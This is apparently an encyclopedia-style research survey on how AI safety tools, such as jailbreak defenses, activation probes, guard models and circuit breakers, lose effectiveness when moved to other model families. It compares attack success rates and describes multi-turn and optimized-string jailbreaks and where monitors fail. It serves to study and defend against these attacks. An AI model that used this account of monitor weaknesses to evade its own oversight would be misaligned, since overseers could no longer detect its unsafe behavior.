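# Overfitting of AI safety tools to the model family they were developed on

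## What does it mean for a safety tool to be overfitted to one model?

In machine learning, overfitting means fitting a method so closely to the cases it was developed on that it does worse on new ones. Those cases are usually data, but a safety tool for language models can also overfit to the model it was developed on. Its developers pick an open model that takes little compute to run, try variants of an idea on it, keep the variant that scores best, and publish that score. When other people use the tool on other models, it may work about as well, do nothing, or make matters worse.

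A safety tool is any method meant to prevent, detect or correct unsafe behavior of a language model. Jailbreak defenses are meant to stop prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Researchers usually score them by the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer. Other tools work on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to predict a property such as harmfulness or deception. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations during use to change what the model does. A guard model is a separate model that reads prompts or outputs as text and labels them safe or unsafe. Probes and guard models that check a model in use are called monitors. Alignment training methods change the model's own weights.

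Some safety tools depend more than others on the model they were developed for. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that text-level guards are easier to reuse across models, because any model's output is text, but that they cannot read a model's internal state before it answers. Probes can read that state, but they are tied to the internal geometry of one set of weights. Duan also observes that most earlier work on such probes tested them only on the model they were developed for.

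### Models and families

The development model is the model on which someone designed, tuned and selected a tool. The target model is the one on which the finished tool is used or tested. The two often belong to the same model family, a set of models from one developer that share an architecture line and a training recipe, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) defines a model family in nearly the same way, but adds that members differ in size and in whether they have had instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as one consistent architecture in several sizes.

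Under either definition, models in the same family can differ internally. The three sizes of Llama 2 were trained on the same corpus with the same protocol, but *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) stresses that they are distinct models, each with its own initial weights. Other models in a family are more closely related. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models give in to a user's pushback, includes three small Llama models derived from a common parent, and it warns that the differences among them are smaller than independent training would produce.

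How models are grouped into families is also a matter of convention. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) counts Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as three families. By that count, a tool moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is being used on a different family, even though the same company developed both models.

A held-out family is a model family used only for the final test, not to design, tune or select the tool. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside safety. It trains a model to propose improvements to other models. One of its experiments removed every record about the Qwen3 family from the training material and then tested the system on Qwen3.

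Holding out a single model is a weaker test than holding out its family. Bakker and Louizos (2026) run both tests in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They use a pool of six models (two Llama, three Qwen and one Mistral), and each model in turn is the target while the other five supply the safety probes. When a Llama model is the target, the other Llama model is still among the sources. So they also test on "external" families (Google's Gemma 3, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS), and they fix the probes and all choices among them before using any of these models.

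The literature has no settled name for what goes wrong when such a test fails. Da Silva and colleagues write of a "generalization blind spot" in research on steering. Bakker and Louizos name the goal, "portable" monitoring. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* cautions against extrapolating from any single family, including from its own results. Zhong and Liu (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets*, use the term "architecture overfitting" for a similar problem in the neighboring field of dataset distillation. Researchers in that field use one network to compress a large training set into a few synthetic examples, and other kinds of network then learn poorly from them.

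"Development-model overfitting" is a descriptive label for the part of a safety tool's measured benefit that depends on peculiarities of the model it was developed on and disappears on other models. Overfitting is a matter of degree, and a tool that loses half its benefit on a new model family can still be worth having.

### Frozen transfer, refitting and retuning

"We tried it on another model" can mean three quite different experiments.

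In frozen transfer, the finished tool is applied to a new model without retraining any part of it on labeled data from that model. Guard models are normally used this way, but it is a severe test for a probe because two models can store the same information along unrelated directions. Bakker and Louizos could move ordinary probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B because the models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, but the probes performed at chance.

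Refitting repeats the method with the same settings on the new model, for example by training a new probe at the same relative depth. It needs labeled examples but no new search for settings. When frozen transfer fails and refitting works, the new model contains the information, and only the tool's way of reading it was specific to the old model.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the early part of a model's solution to a mathematics problem, whether the answer would be correct. They first re-expressed each activation as its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, which gives all models common coordinates. Probes trained on other models and then frozen scored 52.4 to 53.1 on GPT-OSS-20B, where 50 is chance. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 78.5 to 78.7, so its activations did contain a signal that the frozen probes missed.

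Retuning goes further and also searches for the layer, strength of the push and number of components that work best on the new model. Da Silva and colleagues tested how much this can matter with function vectors. A function vector condenses worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a single vector. Adding it to the activations should make the model do the task without seeing the examples. They tried 11 such tasks across dozens of models and counted how often adding the vector gave at least 90% of the accuracy that the same model achieves with five examples in its prompt. This happened in 20% of the model-task combinations with the original work's default settings, and in 52% after a search over settings.

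Both counts are generous, because even the "default" one allows each model its best layer. Strict refitting would do no better than 20%. The gap between 20% and 52% is what the old settings cost on new models, and the remaining 48% is a more serious matter, since for those combinations no setting in the search was good enough. A failure after retuning casts doubt on the assumption behind the method, at least for that model. (It never quite proves the point, as a wider search might have found something.)

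The practical consequences differ too. If only frozen transfer fails, the user of a new model has to collect labels and train again. If refitting also fails, the user needs a tuning budget and a trustworthy way to compare settings, which may not exist for rare behaviors such as deception. If retuning fails, the user needs another tool. Training methods have to run again on every new model, so frozen transfer does not apply to them and refitting is the first test they can face.

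### Measuring what survives

Most papers on detectors report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, or 50 where authors use a scale of 100. Comparing raw values flatters a failed transfer. Suppose a probe scores 0.95 on its own model and its copy scores 0.60 on another. The copy seems to keep 63% of the performance, but a coin toss would "keep" 53%. The remedy is to subtract chance from both scores:

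retention ratio = (AUROC of the transferred tool − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own tool − 0.5)

A ratio of 1 means the transferred tool does as well as one built on the target, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. The frozen mathematics probes on GPT-OSS-20B retain 8% to 11%.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this ratio for probes transferred between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Each probe passes through a linear map fitted between the two models' activations on neutral text, without labels for the probed concept. Across twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probes retained 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The lowest figure is for a truthfulness probe transferred from Llama to Qwen. Qwen's own probe has an AUROC of 0.961, which is 0.461 above chance, and the transferred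 probe keeps 81% of that margin, for an AUROC of about 0.87. The amount of regularization was chosen using the target's labels, so this is not strictly frozen transfer, but the best value was similar in all three models and the choice cannot have mattered much.

The ratio has weaknesses at both ends of the scale. Near the top, it understates losses because AUROC barely changes once two groups of examples are well separated. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the same results to a measure of the distance between the groups, the carried probes kept only 65% to 79%. Near the bottom, where the target's own tool is hardly better than chance, the ratio's denominator is close to zero. One of Gemma's own directions for sentiment scored 0.631, and directions from other models produced ratios above 2. Sadeghi and Becker leave the ratio undefined when the target's own score is below 0.6. That minimum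 seems sensible, though perhaps low.

AUROC also averages over all alarm thresholds, whereas a deployed monitor runs at one that keeps false alarms rare. Bakker and Louizos found larger transfer losses when they measured recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, which is the share of true cases a probe catches while flagging one in ten harmless examples. A probe with 85% retention on AUROC can therefore have a larger loss at the threshold used in deployment.

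### How selection alone causes overfitting

A probe's weights suit the model they were trained on. Less obviously, a tool can overfit to a model without any training, because its developers tried several versions on that model and kept the best one.

Suppose a researcher compares several configurations of a tool (different layers, prompts or strengths). Write the benefit of configuration i on model m as

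benefit(i, m) = common(i) + specific(i, m)

The common part is what the configuration contributes on every model. The specific part comes from how well it happens to suit model m. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* suggests how specific parts can arise. It compares the directions that four kinds of user pushback take in a model's activations, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the five Qwen models, the least similar pair of directions had a cosine between 0.67 and 0.87. In Llama-8B, it was 0.25. Someone working on Qwen could reasonably use one direction for all four kinds of pushback, but that choice would be much harder to justify on Llama-8B.

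In an invented example, a researcher measures the benefit of 20 configurations without error. The common and specific parts of the benefit are independent and normally distributed across configurations, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. The total benefit on the development model therefore has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 9.3 points better than the average configuration.

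If the common and specific parts are independent and normally distributed, the expected common share of any total equals the common share of the variance, which is 9/25, or 36%. On a new family, the winner should therefore keep, on average, 0.36 × 9.3, or about 3.4 points. The other 6 were real on the development model but don't transfer, because the new family has its own specific parts, which average zero. Those parts also vary a good deal, and in roughly one case out of four the winner would do worse on the new family than the average configuration.

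If the researcher instead chooses by the average over four families, the published number is lower but the chosen tool is better. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and cuts the standard deviation of the specific part from 4 to 2. The total variance is then 9 + 4 = 13, the standard deviation is 3.6, and the winner appears about 6.7 points better than average. The common part accounts for 9/13 of that advantage, so about 4.7 points carry over to a fifth family.

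The proportion of the gain that carries over to other families depends on the two invented standard deviations. If they were swapped, the winner on one model would still appear 9.3 points better but would keep 6.0. This proportion can't be determined from a single model's results, which is why tests on other families are worthwhile. With the original standard deviations, trying 10 configurations instead of 20 leaves the proportion at 36%: the winner appears 7.7 points better and keeps 2.8. A longer search on one model therefore does improve the tool elsewhere in this example, but it inflates the published figure faster. A user who reran all 20 configurations on the new family would find a winner worth 9.3 points there, so success after retuning is no evidence that the original settings transfer.

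Decision theorists have long known about the underlying effect. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Here, a tool's benefit on the development model serves as the estimate of its benefit on other models. That estimate is too high on average for the configuration that scored best, even though it would be unbiased for one chosen in advance.

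### Overfitted to the data, or never effective

Selection can also go wrong on a single model because of noise in the data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studies searches for the best settings of ordinary machine-learning models. It defines overtuning as ending a search on settings with a higher true error than settings selected earlier in that search. Among runs that found a real improvement at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning, while in about 10% the final settings were worse than the starting ones.

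Overfitting to a validation set happens because the set is finite, so some candidates score well by chance and the search selects them. More validation data reduces this problem but does not reduce overfitting to the development model. In the invented example, the researcher measures performance perfectly, as if with unlimited test prompts, and the winning candidate still loses 6 points on the next model family. The two problems can occur together, and probes are known to lose accuracy when only the data change. A fair test of transfer between models therefore keeps the data fixed, or at least reports how the same change of data affects performance on the development model.

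A tool may also fail on new models because it never had the advertised benefit. DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, shows how this problem can combine with a real dependence on the model. When choosing the next word, it favors words whose probability rises between an earlier layer of the model and the last layer. Its inventors reported results only on Llama 1. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they reported that DoLa raised one score for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original calculation had mistaken certain raw scores for log-probabilities. With the correct formula, the 0.64 fell to 0.52.

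About half of the reported gain was a measurement error that would have occurred on any model. The other 11 points were real on Llama 1. With settings chosen separately for each model, the same score stayed at 0.49 on Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on Qwen 2 7B. It rose clearly only on Pythia 6.9B, an older research model, from 0.37 to 0.52. That exception suggests that DoLa exploits something only a few models share. Da Silva and colleagues looked for this property in the models' layers. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rise sharply at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers does little to show which answer is true.

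## Which jailbreak defenses worked on one model and not on another?

Like DoLa, jailbreak defenses can rely on features that only some models have, and some types of defense depend much more than others on the model they protect.

The simplest defenses add text to the prompt. Two common additions are a self-reminder, which is an instruction to answer responsibly and refuse harmful requests, and an example of a harmful request followed by a refusal. Both depend on what the model learned in safety training, because neither gives it any new ability to recognize harm.

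Other defenses rewrite the user's prompt. In paraphrasing, a language model restates the prompt in different words. Retokenization splits words into unusual pieces. SmoothLLM sends the model several copies with random character changes and takes a vote among the answers. Each method aims to destroy the exact wording that an attack needs while keeping ordinary requests readable. The protected model still has to understand the altered text and refuse any harmful request that remains.

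A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model rates as very improbable. It catches attacks that append nonsense strings found by automated search, but not attacks written in fluent prose. Any language model can supply the rating, so the filter doesn't depend on the protected model. Most guard models don't either, since their only input is text.

Two other detectors, Gradient Cuff and GradSafe, use the internals of the protected model. Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse shifts when the prompt changes slightly, and blocks prompts for which this sensitivity exceeds a threshold. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and computes the gradient, which describes how training on that pair would change the model's weights. It then compares this gradient with those of known unsafe prompts. Both methods have little to measure in a model that hardly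 ever refuses.

Finally, developers can train a defense into the weights. Circuit breakers, the best-known such method, change the model's activations on harmful content so that they no longer lead to a usable answer.

### The same guardrails on Llama 3 and Vicuna

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison. It tested nine guardrails, the paper's term for defenses that don't change the model's weights, against nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. Vicuna is an older chat model that learned to refuse mainly by imitating another chatbot's answers. Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on Llama 3 and 64.9% of the time on Vicuna.

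An attack succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own refusals. Wang, Ji and colleagues separate the two by also reporting a pass rate, the share of attack prompts that the guardrail lets through. The table shows some of their results in percent. For guard models with two versions, the figures are for the one that checks the prompt before the model answers.

| Guardrail | What it reads | Pass rate, Llama 3 | Pass rate, Vicuna | Attack success, Llama 3 | Attack success, Vicuna |
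|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 23.7 | 64.9 |
| GuardReasoner | prompt text | 28.0 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| WildGuard | prompt text | 35.2 | 35.2 | 14.3 | 18.5 |
| Prompt Guard | prompt text | 59.7 | 59.6 | 16.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama Guard | prompt text | 70.4 | 80.2 | 22.7 | 50.6 |
| SmoothLLM | answers to altered prompts | 49.0 | 84.9 | 30.3 | 53.7 |
| Gradient Cuff | the model's tendency to refuse | 26.9 | 57.2 | 14.8 | 41.1 |
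| GradSafe | the model's gradients | 64.0 | 99.5 | 22.4 | 63.9 |

GradSafe let almost everything through on Vicuna, but it had achieved little on Llama 3 either. Gradient Cuff was the only guardrail that markedly reduced the success rate of X-Teaming on Llama 3, from 91% to 64%. X-Teaming is an attack in which other language models spread a harmful request over several turns and adapt to the answers. On Vicuna, the rate fell only from 96% to 93% with Gradient Cuff, a difference that could easily be noise with 100 prompts.

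Averaged over all nine attacks, however, Gradient Cuff prevented about the same share of otherwise successful attacks on both models (38% on Llama 3 and 37% on Vicuna), even though it let through twice the share of attack prompts on Vicuna. Llama 3 refuses most attack prompts on its own, so many of the prompts that Gradient Cuff blocked there would have failed anyway. On Vicuna it blocked fewer prompts, but more of them would otherwise have succeeded.

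Some of the attacks were tailored to each model, but three of the nine prompt sets were identical for Llama 3 and Vicuna, so they isolate the effect of changing the model. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, Gradient Cuff missed 5.8% on Llama 3 and 35.1% on Vicuna, while GradSafe missed 59.9% and 99.4%. On ActorAttack's multi-turn prompts, Gradient Cuff missed 64.8% on Llama 3 and 80.5% on Vicuna. It did better on Vicuna on the third set, harmful requests in Bengali, missing none of them compared with 14.9% on Llama 3.

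A guard model that reads only the prompt must give the same verdicts on identical prompts, and Llama Guard did. The difference between its two scores, 70.4% and 80.2%, therefore comes entirely from the attacks tailored to each model. This effect can be large. The perplexity filter used Llama 2 to rate the prompts in both tests, yet it caught 38% of the nonsense strings optimized against Llama 3 and 96% of those optimized against Vicuna.

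Wang, Ji and colleagues attribute the losses of Gradient Cuff and GradSafe to their reliance on the protected model's internal representations and alignment (here, its trained tendency to refuse harm). Vicuna has less of that tendency, so the two methods have less to rely on. This explanation is plausible and fits GradSafe's collapse well, but the Bengali result doesn't fit the simple version of it. Vicuna also differs from Llama 3 in size, age and training recipe, and a comparison of two models can't show which difference matters.

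GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, transferred best, with similar results on Llama 3 and Vicuna. Most of its remaining failures were against X-Teaming, an attack that still succeeded 92% of the time on Llama 3 and 94% on Vicuna. Without X-Teaming, the average attack success rate would be 3.7% on Llama 3 and 5.8% on Vicuna.

### Reminders and rewritten prompts

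If some defenses rely on the protected model's alignment, self-reminders should help well-aligned models most. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, with 59 small models from 15 families. In the families that already resisted attacks fairly well, a self-reminder cut attack success to between 54% and 86% of its original value. It did little in the less resistant families, and attack success rose slightly in MobileLLaMA.

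The models' answers suggest why. Under one attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer began with "Sure", then identified the request as malicious and changed course. H2O-Danube2-1.8B's answer included a statement that it should answer safely, but still contained harmful content. The reminder hardly changed the MobileLLaMA models' answers. These results are better evidence for borrowed alignment than the comparison of Llama 3 with Vicuna because they cover many families, although the families still differ in more than their safety training.

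Retokenization depended less on a model's alignment. It cut average attack success to about 20% for most attacks, though some models, such as those in the StableLM family, stayed between 20% and 60%. It worked partly by confusing models, as when one small model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. Retokenization would presumably make models misread ordinary requests too.

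Paraphrasing showed the sharpest contrast between two models, but the evidence is very thin. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) attacked seven models but tested defenses on only two, with 20 prompts each. With paraphrasing, attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. A self-reminder cut attack success by 40 percentage points on both models.

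Successful attacks on Mistral rose only from 10 to 12, which means nothing by itself. But attacks on Llama fell from 9 to 1, and the lack of a similar drop on Mistral needs explaining. One possible reason is that each model paraphrased its own prompts, and Mistral may simply have been worse at paraphrasing. Another is that the automatic judge for this test looked for a fixed list of refusal phrases and missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. In the main experiment, Niloy and Rahaman found at least 80 refusals that the judge had counted as successful attacks, all from two Llama models and 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's starting figure of 45% is therefore probably too high, and so is the apparent benefit of paraphrasing. Niloy and Rahaman call the defense results provisional and recommend testing every defense on the model that will use it. The advice is sound, but their data don't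 show how often a defense fails to carry over to another model.

### Choosing a defense on one model and using it on another

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, note that developers design and validate most jailbreak defenses on a single model. Their experiment in effect tested for overfitting to the development model. The defense was a single example of an attack followed by a refusal, placed before every prompt. They tried 220 such examples on each of 23 development models and kept the one that worked best on each. They then applied the selected examples unchanged to other models, 51 of which were included in the analysis.

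For 30 of those target models, the development models included one from the same provider. With a judge that looks for refusal phrases, the winner from the same provider lowered attack success by 28.6 percentage points, but this was statistically no better than the winner from a randomly chosen development model or unoptimized examples drawn at random from the pool. (With a language model as judge, winners from random development models did slightly better than random examples.) Only winners from the development model that behaved most like the target clearly beat those from the same provider.

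In terms of the invented example with 20 configurations, almost any refusal example helps almost any model, and that benefit carries over. The winner's extra advantage is mostly limited to the model on which it won. A second experiment supports this reading, because selection carried over when the weights stayed the same. Helm and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 copies of one Gemma model that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The transferred winners beat random examples on 91% of the targets, and about half of the development copies had picked the same winner.

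With the optimized examples, however, the development models answered only 41% of harmless requests, down from 73%. In a smaller check on new attacks, attack success fell by roughly as much as refusals of harmless prompts rose. The benefit that transferred so well may have been mostly a general readiness to refuse.

### Defenses trained into the weights

Circuit breakers first appeared in 2024 in versions for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Later tests differ on how well they protect Mistral, but the results are compatible because the tests used different attacks. *TraceRouter++* (2026) used text attacks and reports that circuit breakers stopped 90.6% of them on Mistral, 84 percentage points more than the undefended model stopped. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) used embedding attacks, which change the numerical form of the input directly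 and so are far less constrained than text attacks. It found that these attacks succeeded much more often on Mistral than on Llama 3, against both circuit breakers and its own related method.

Circuit breakers had worse side effects on Llama 3 than on Mistral. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that models defended this way answered harmless requests with gibberish 77% of the time on Llama 3 and 22% on Mistral. The requests were chosen to look harmful, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Ordinary scores can miss the problem entirely because gibberish is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. The contrastive method's developers reported that their Mistral model kept its general language abilities, but Wertheizer and colleagues found gibberish in 33.6% of its answers to the same harmless requests.

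These results are for Llama 3 and Mistral, the models circuit breakers were released with, so they don't show a failure to transfer to other families. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, retrained circuit breakers on Qwen-2.5-7B. With the Llama settings, this reduced attack success only weakly. *HARC* then raised the strength parameter from 10 to 32, trained for 500 steps instead of 150, quadrupled the batch size and tried other pairs of layers. The reduction on Qwen was still only partial, and the result was worse than on Llama.

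Retuning didn't close the gap, so the settings are probably not the only cause. But this was a single attempt by researchers who had reimplemented the training code and whose own method looks better if circuit breakers do badly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found partial benefits from circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. It studied a different threat, in which someone fine-tunes the model on ten harmful examples. Its results therefore show that circuit breakers can have some effect in these model families, but don't measure how well they stop jailbreaks.

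Adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it to refuse the attacks that work, is a clearer success. Wang, He and colleagues applied one version, R2D2, to three vulnerable small models from the StableLM and H2O-Danube families, and the average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%. The protection depended on the attack. The success rate fell to zero for the attack used in training but hardly changed for Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns. A developer who tested only on Crescendo might wrongly conclude that R2D2 doesn't work on these models.

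Wertheizer and colleagues also built their own defense, which trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model. They tested it on five models from four families, and attacks optimized on other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on any of the five. For each defended model, they separately chose the frozen model and the set of prompts used to push the two models' representations apart. The result therefore shows that the method works when retuned for each model, but doesn't show that one set of choices would work for all five.

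### When the attack is what failed to transfer

That 1.1% also points to a problem with many tests of defenses. Automated attacks often search for a string of text that makes one model comply, and researchers may reuse these strings on other models to save computing time. If a defended model resists them, the defense may have worked, or the strings may have failed on that model even without it.

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested whether strings that jailbreak one model when added to a prompt also work on others. It measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful answers across 13 open models. In the first experiment, the strings were optimized on three sets of models that earlier work had recommended for making transferable attacks. They worked on some of the other models, but their average effect was close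 to zero on all six models that had been safety-trained on preferences between answers. Strings didn't transfer reliably even within a family, since those optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter version, or the other way round.

The belief that these attacks transfer well came from a 2023 study of fewer open models. Meade and colleagues reproduced a sample of its results and attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested. Testing on too few models can make attacks, like defenses, look more general than they are.

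They also show how misleading a mild test can be. Several models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers looked almost as safe as the preference-trained ones when asked harmful questions directly. But after 100 steps of searching for a string on the model itself, the attack had raised harmful answers by 40 percentage points or more on most of the imitators. It had not raised them at all on the two preference-trained models used for comparison. (One small preference-trained model gave way as fast as the imitators, so the training method is not the whole explanation.)

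Meade and colleagues did not test defenses, but the results for *AnchorRep* show what their findings mean for such tests. In one experiment, attacks from five other models succeeded 5.3% of the time without the defense and 2.7% with it, so reporting "97.3% blocked" would overstate the defense's effect. Wertheizer and colleagues also attacked the defended models directly. On two larger models, direct embedding attacks still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time. On Llama 3, the defense reduced the success rate of an attack that rephrases requests from 50% to 42%. The embedding attacks are also stronger, so they don't isolate the effect of borrowing attacks from other models, but they do show that a success rate near 1% guarantees little.

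A similar gap arises on a single model when researchers find attacks on the undefended version and replay them on the defended one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter this way. Both looked much stronger against nonsense strings than against attacks in ordinary language. Replaying attacks doesn't measure how well an attacker who knew about the defense could find prompts that get past it.

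*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of defenses across models, tested nine defenses and 19 attacks on 49 models. The defenses consistently reduced attack success by about a third to a half, and paraphrasing was among the strongest. The defenses therefore transferred well across these models, and it is unlikely that paraphrasing generally fails on new ones. Unlike the test by Niloy and Rahaman, *PandaGuard* used the same helper model (Llama-3.1-8B) in every defense, so differences in paraphrasing skill did not affect the results.

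But the same Llama model also generated the attack prompts for all 49 targets. Without any defense, fewer than 3% of these prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, so a defense had very few successful attacks to prevent. Those models may be robust, or the prompts may have been poorly suited to them. The low starting rates also help explain why Shen and colleagues saw the largest benefits on weak models, whereas self-reminders helped most on small models that were already fairly safe. Shen and colleagues' results also combine several types of defense, most of which rely less on the model's own judgment than a reminder does.

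A defense can look better on a new model family than on the model it was built for if researchers test it with attacks developed on the old family. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better between models that are more alike, so the reused attacks are likely to be weak on an unfamiliar family. To avoid this, researchers need to develop attacks against the defended target model itself and report how often the same attacks succeed without the defense.

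## Why does a probe trained on one model fail on another, and how can it be carried over?

A probe, unlike a guard model, depends on the activations of one particular model. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights are useful only if each activation represents the same thing as it did during training.

Models differ in width, the number of activations that each layer computes per token. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Models also differ in depth, so layer 20 may be near the end of one model and in the middle of another. Even models with the same width and depth differ in basis, meaning which directions in the activations represent which concepts. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in it favors storing a concept along one direction over another. In principle,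 one could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust the weights that read and write them so that the outputs stayed exactly the same, but probes trained before the rotation would then fail.

### A probe that reads the wrong coordinate

Suppose model A has only two activations. The first is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and the second is 1 if the prompt is a question and 0 if it is a command. Model B computes the same two facts but stores them in the opposite order. A probe trained on A has the weights (1, 0), so its score is the first activation.

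| Prompt | Activations in A | Activations in B | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful command | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless question | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless command | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The probe separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly on A, but on B it detects questions instead. Of the four possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe on B ranks one correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties on two. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5, which is chance.

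Model B has lost no information, and a linear map that swaps its two activations restores the perfect score. Finding this map requires no labels, only running the same prompts through both models and comparing the activations.

In the real case mentioned earlier, Bakker and Louizos moved probes for unsafe responses directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 4,096 activations. The average AUROC over two datasets and both directions was 49.7 out of 100. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and Toxic-chat, a collection of real user conversations.

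An average near chance can hide large errors in both directions. In the same comparison on trivia questions, the average over 24 tests was 48.0, but individual tests ranged from 19.6 to 69.5. A score far below 50 means the old probe happens to point partly the wrong way in the new model, so it ranks examples in reverse.

### What identical outputs guarantee

In the example, B's activations are a linear rearrangement of A's. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the last layers of any two models with identical outputs are related in a similar way.

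Let h(x) be the last layer's activations for an input x, written as a vector of d numbers. A readout matrix W, with one row for each word or word piece in the vocabulary, turns them into scores W h(x) for the possible next words. A second model has activations h′(x) and a readout matrix W′. The theorem has four conditions:

- Both models have the same width d in the last layer.
- Their scores agree, so W′h′(x) = W h(x) for every input in the comparison.
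- The vectors h(x) span all d dimensions.
- Both readout matrices have rank d, so every direction in the activations affects some score.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that h′(x) = G h(x) for all these inputs. Because W′ has rank d, there is a matrix L with LW′ = I. Multiplying the second condition by L gives h′(x) = LW h(x), so G = LW. Substituting h′(x) = G h(x) into the second condition gives W′G = W, because the vectors h(x) span the whole space. Since W has rank d, G can't map any nonzero vector to zero, so it is invertible.

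Some models also add a constant to each word's score. The relation then becomes h′(x) = G h(x) + b, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). Lee and Kondor extend the result to models that give the same probabilities instead of the same scores, under a slightly stronger condition on the readout matrices.

They also cover approximate agreement. If the two models' score vectors differ by at most ε (as a root mean square over the inputs), the activations match after a linear map up to an error of at most ε/σ. Here, σ measures how strongly the second readout responds to the direction that affects it least. When σ is small, this bound is weak, so two models can produce similar scores and still differ in directions that barely affect those scores. A safety probe may well depend on such directions, since its purpose is often to detect what the output doesn't show.

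The theorem has a narrow scope. Independently trained models don't have identical outputs, and many pairs have different widths. It also covers only the last layer, while safety probes usually read earlier ones. Lee and Kondor note that the relation between middle layers need not be affine. Two models could reach the same outputs through different intermediate steps, and then no map could recover from one model's activations what only the other computes. The theorem makes affine maps a sensible first choice, but experiments have to show whether they work.

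Any transfer also requires the target model to contain the relevant information. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested this for steps in mathematical reasoning in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They counted a step as important if a model could no longer reach the right answer without it. They then fed one model's reasoning to another and trained a new probe on the second model's activations to predict which steps were important to the first. Across all pairs of five models, these probes were about as accurate as probes on the first model's own activations. Because each probe was trained from scratch with labels, the result is evidence that the models share this information, but not that they represent it in the same coordinates.

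### Two rules for linear maps

With a linear map between two models, carrying over a probe or a steering vector is simple algebra, but the two need different rules, and it is easy to use the wrong one.

Call the development model's activations h_D and the target model's h_T. Running the same unlabeled texts through both models yields pairs of activations, and least squares can then fit a map in each direction:

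forward: h_T ≈ F h_D + f

reverse: h_D ≈ R h_T + r

A probe with weights w and constant b gives the score w·h_D + b. On the target, h_D isn't available, so the reverse map has to estimate it:

w·(R h_T + r) + b = (Rᵀw)·h_T + (w·r + b)

The probe's new weights are therefore Rᵀw, the old weights multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant changes too.

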